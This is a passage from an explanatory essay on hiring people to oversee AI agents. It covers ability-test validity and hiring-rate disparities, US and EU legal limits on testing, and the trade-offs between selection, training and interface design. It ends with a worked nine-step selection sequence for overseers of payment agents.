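A gap in test scores predicts a smaller gap in performance. With a validity of 0.31, a difference of 0.79 in ability scores would predict a difference of only about 0.24 in performance. A strict pass mark on an ability test can therefore exclude many more people from one group than their likely performance would justify.

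Employers long accepted this in order to get good predictions, but the trade-off now looks smaller. With the earlier validity estimates, removing the ability test from a set of six tools cut their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46. With the new estimates, combined validity falls only from 0.61 to 0.56, according to Sackett and colleagues. Berry, Lievens and colleagues, in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, conclude that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and greatly reduces differences in hiring rates. But they find that raising the less successful group's hiring rate to 80 per cent of the other's still requires some loss of validity.

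This result depends on the disputed corrections and on having several other good tools. An employer with only an interview and an ability test would lose more by dropping the ability test, with validity falling from 0.48 to 0.42. The result also concerns overall performance, so it doesn't show whether reasoning tests are worth keeping for people who must quickly work out what an AI agent has done.

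### Legal limits

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. After the offer, they may do so if they examine everyone entering the same kind of job. A questionnaire designed to detect depression counts as a medical examination, while one about carefulness at work generally doesn't. A stress test that measures heart rate or cortisol would probably count as one, but timing how quickly a candidate halts a simulated agent would not.

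Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, applicants can challenge a test that rejects a much larger share of one racial group or sex. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. US agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a group's hiring rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The same law forbids employers from correcting the disparity by setting different pass marks for different groups. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give these cases low priority, but it did not change the statute.

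The EU has no single rule on when employers may ask medical questions, so the rules depend largely on national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as sensitive and restricts their use. However, EU law requires examinations for some safety-critical jobs. Train drivers, for example, must show that they are medically and psychologically fit. EU and US law both require reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. An employer can defend a thirty-second limit on a test more easily if overseers have thirty seconds to act on the job than if the limit only makes the test harder.

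Using AI to choose overseers brings further legal duties. The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, so from December 2027 an employer who uses one will have to assign a competent person to oversee it. The Act already bans AI that infers emotions from faces or voices in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance extends the ban to recruitment. Software that claims to detect a nervous candidate from a video interview is therefore a poor choice on both legal and scientific grounds. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions. In New York City, employers who use automated hiring tools have needed an independent bias audit since 2023.

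### Selection compared with training and design

An employer could spend the money for selection on training or a better interface instead. No study seems to have compared the three for AI overseers, but we can make a rough estimate of the gain from selection. Suppose applicants' long-run rates of catching faults have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Hiring the top-scoring fifth would then raise the average catch rate by about 10 points if the tools predict fault-catching with a validity of 0.48, and by about 4 points if the validity is 0.20.

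In the coding-agent experiment, the catch rate rose by 24 percentage points after feedback, though nobody checked whether the gain lasted. Even if half of that gain came from practice, feedback would improve the catch rate as much as careful hiring, and it would also help overseers who are already in the job.

Gains from interface design are less certain. In the used-car experiment, people with the fullest display were more accurate but caught fewer of the AI's errors. An employer therefore has to test a new display with planted faults before relying on it.

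In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science what would help them oversee AI. Workshop participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, and asked for a clearer role, more insight into the AI's decisions and contact with other overseers. They then designed their ideal interfaces on paper, but paper designs can't show how many more errors an overseer would catch.

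Working conditions also affect whom to hire. Sackett and colleagues suggest that employers can select for maximum performance if training, leadership and culture already bring people's everyday work close to their best. An employer that rotates overseers every half-hour and plants faults to keep them alert can look mainly for people who reason well under pressure. But if one person will be alone with a screen all night, the employer needs evidence of how candidates perform after several quiet hours.

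### A worked selection sequence

Suppose a company needs five people to oversee AI agents that pay suppliers, and 100 people apply. The sequence below puts cheap tests first and expensive exercises last. It leaves out personality questionnaires, because applicants can fake them, and physiological stress tests, which are hard to interpret and which the law restricts. It also gives no credit for years of AI use.

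"Evidence" means studies of ordinary jobs or similar work support the step, though none of these studies covered AI overseers in real emergencies. "Judgement" means the step is reasonable but largely untested.

| Step | Candidates left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List how the agents can fail, and decide how many false halts are worth accepting to prevent one miss. | 100 | Judgement: the costs depend on the company. |
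| 2. Give everyone a timed knowledge test about payments and how they go wrong. | 100 | Evidence: such tests predict ordinary performance, and skilled programmers caught more of a coding agent's defects. |
| 3. Set a low pass mark on that test. | About 70 | Judgement: no study shows where the mark should be. |
| 4. Add a monitoring test in which candidates stop a simulated system themselves, and keep those with the best combined scores. | 20 | Judgement: related abilities predict performance with automation in laboratories, but hardly anyone has compared monitoring tests with later work. |
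| 5. Hold structured interviews with two independent interviewers, and add the ratings to the total. | 10 | Evidence: structured interviews have the highest average validity for ordinary performance. |
| 6. Teach the remaining candidates to use the system, then run ten short scenarios with both faults and sound events. | Those who pass | Judgement: ten scenarios are far more reliable than one, but nobody has checked them against real halts. |
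| 7. Rank those who pass by their total score and make conditional offers. Carry out any medical checks only now. | Up to 5 | Evidence: a combination of different tools usually predicts better than one. |
| 8. Plant faults in the new overseers' work, review a sample of their halts, and retrain anyone who misses too many. | Up to 5 | Evidence: airport screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in covert tests. |
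| 9. Keep all the scores and pool them with those of other employers. | Up to 5 | Judgement: the sample sizes require it, but employers would first have to agree on common measures. |

The company may well find that only three of the last ten candidates pass the scenarios. It could then invite the next few people on the list, or run fewer agents until it finds two more overseers. If it lowered the pass mark to fill the posts, it would be putting the payments in the charge of people who let too many faults through.
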